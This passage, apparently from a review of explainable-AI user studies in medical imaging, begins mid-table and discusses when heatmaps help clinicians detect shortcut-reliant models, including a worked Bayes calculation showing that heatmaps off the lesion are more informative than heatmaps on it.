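| | LIME | 75.9% | 48.0% |
| | GAM | 100% | 64.4% |
| | SHAP | 100% | 67.4% |

The algorithm correctly identified which explanations would help people, and the best explanation was different for each task. The explanations clearly helped people in these tasks, including with finding a fault. But people used only part of the available information, and they had practised on examples of the fault they were looking for. To detect the faulty ages, they also saw one scatter plot of explanations for 1,000 people. Given a single SHAP explanation, even the algorithm reached only 63%.

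### Studies in which explanations helped

More recent medical studies report some benefits, but mostly for diagnosis. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists read 912 CT images, first without heatmaps and then with Grad-CAM heatmaps. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, and they read about 25% faster. Some of these gains may have come from reading the same scans a second time.

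*Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* describes a photograph of a person with Noonan syndrome, a genetic condition, which the AI classified correctly. Clinicians who saw explanations along with the AI's prediction improved more and were more confident than those who saw only the prediction. An expert thought the heatmap had drawn attention to the downward slant of the eyes, a classic sign of the syndrome. A heatmap can help in this way even if the model based its prediction on something else, because the clinician can see the sign in the photograph.

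The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* judged only eight of the studies it covered to have a low risk of bias. In one of them, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy on their own, 87.7% with an AI prediction and 88.5% with SmoothGrad added, but the gain from SmoothGrad was not statistically significant. In another, 118 people without medical training understood and trusted LIME and LRP less than they did altered images that showed what would change the AI's answer.

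Higher trust is not always a benefit. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), people rated heatmaps from networks trained in three ways. Average trust was 2.02 for ordinary training and 3.14 for the method with the cleanest heatmaps, where higher scores mean more trust. One participant praised a heatmap from that method because it "better matches the object", which is a reason to call the heatmap plausible but doesn't show that it is faithful to the model.

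### A heatmap on the lesion and a heatmap off it

*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a radiography study, gives users a heatmap so they can judge whether the AI used the appropriate part of the image. The review *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* warns of an "illusion of interpretability" when a heatmap agrees with what a clinician already believes. Both the check and the warning are reasonable, because a heatmap that highlights an inappropriate area is more informative than one that highlights the expected area.

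Young, Booth and colleagues (2019), in *Deep neural network or dermatologist?*, trained 30 networks to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles. Two of the networks had the same AUROC of 0.85, but on one melanoma the first was right and the second classified it as a mole with 99.6% confidence. The second network's heatmaps marked the dark corners of the photograph. No doctor would diagnose a mole from the corners, so the heatmaps are a good reason to distrust the answer.

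A heatmap on the lesion rules out much less, because the network might have used the wrong property of the lesion, or the explanation method might have just traced its border. Young and colleagues point out that tracing the border is especially dangerous for skin cancer, because doctors use the border in diagnosis and will find such a heatmap convincing. In another of their examples, Grad-CAM covered almost the entire mole, so it didn't show which feature mattered.

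The difference can be put in numbers. Let s be the share of models that rely on a shortcut. Let a be the probability that a shortcut model's heatmap falls on the lesion, and b the same probability for a sound model. Then

P(shortcut | heatmap on lesion) = sa / (sa + (1 − s)b)

P(shortcut | heatmap off lesion) = s(1 − a) / (s(1 − a) + (1 − s)(1 − b))

As an invented example, suppose that 20% of models use a shortcut, and that heatmaps fall on the lesion for 60% of those models and 90% of sound ones. A heatmap on the lesion then lowers the probability of a shortcut only from 20% to 14%, while one off the lesion raises it to 50%. A heatmap off the lesion is a warning only because sound models rarely produce one. If the rate for sound models were also 60%, either result would leave the probability at 20%. The false alarms with watermarks and hospital tags show that this can happen.

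Radiologists in *Hierarchical diagnosis of breast phyllodes tumors enabled by deep learning* were warned that a prediction might be unreliable if the heatmap concentrated beyond the tumour's edge. Such explicit advice may be necessary, because clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' survey often followed the prediction even when the heatmap highlighted bone. The advice also needs a next step to rule out a false alarm, such as covering the highlighted area and running the model again.
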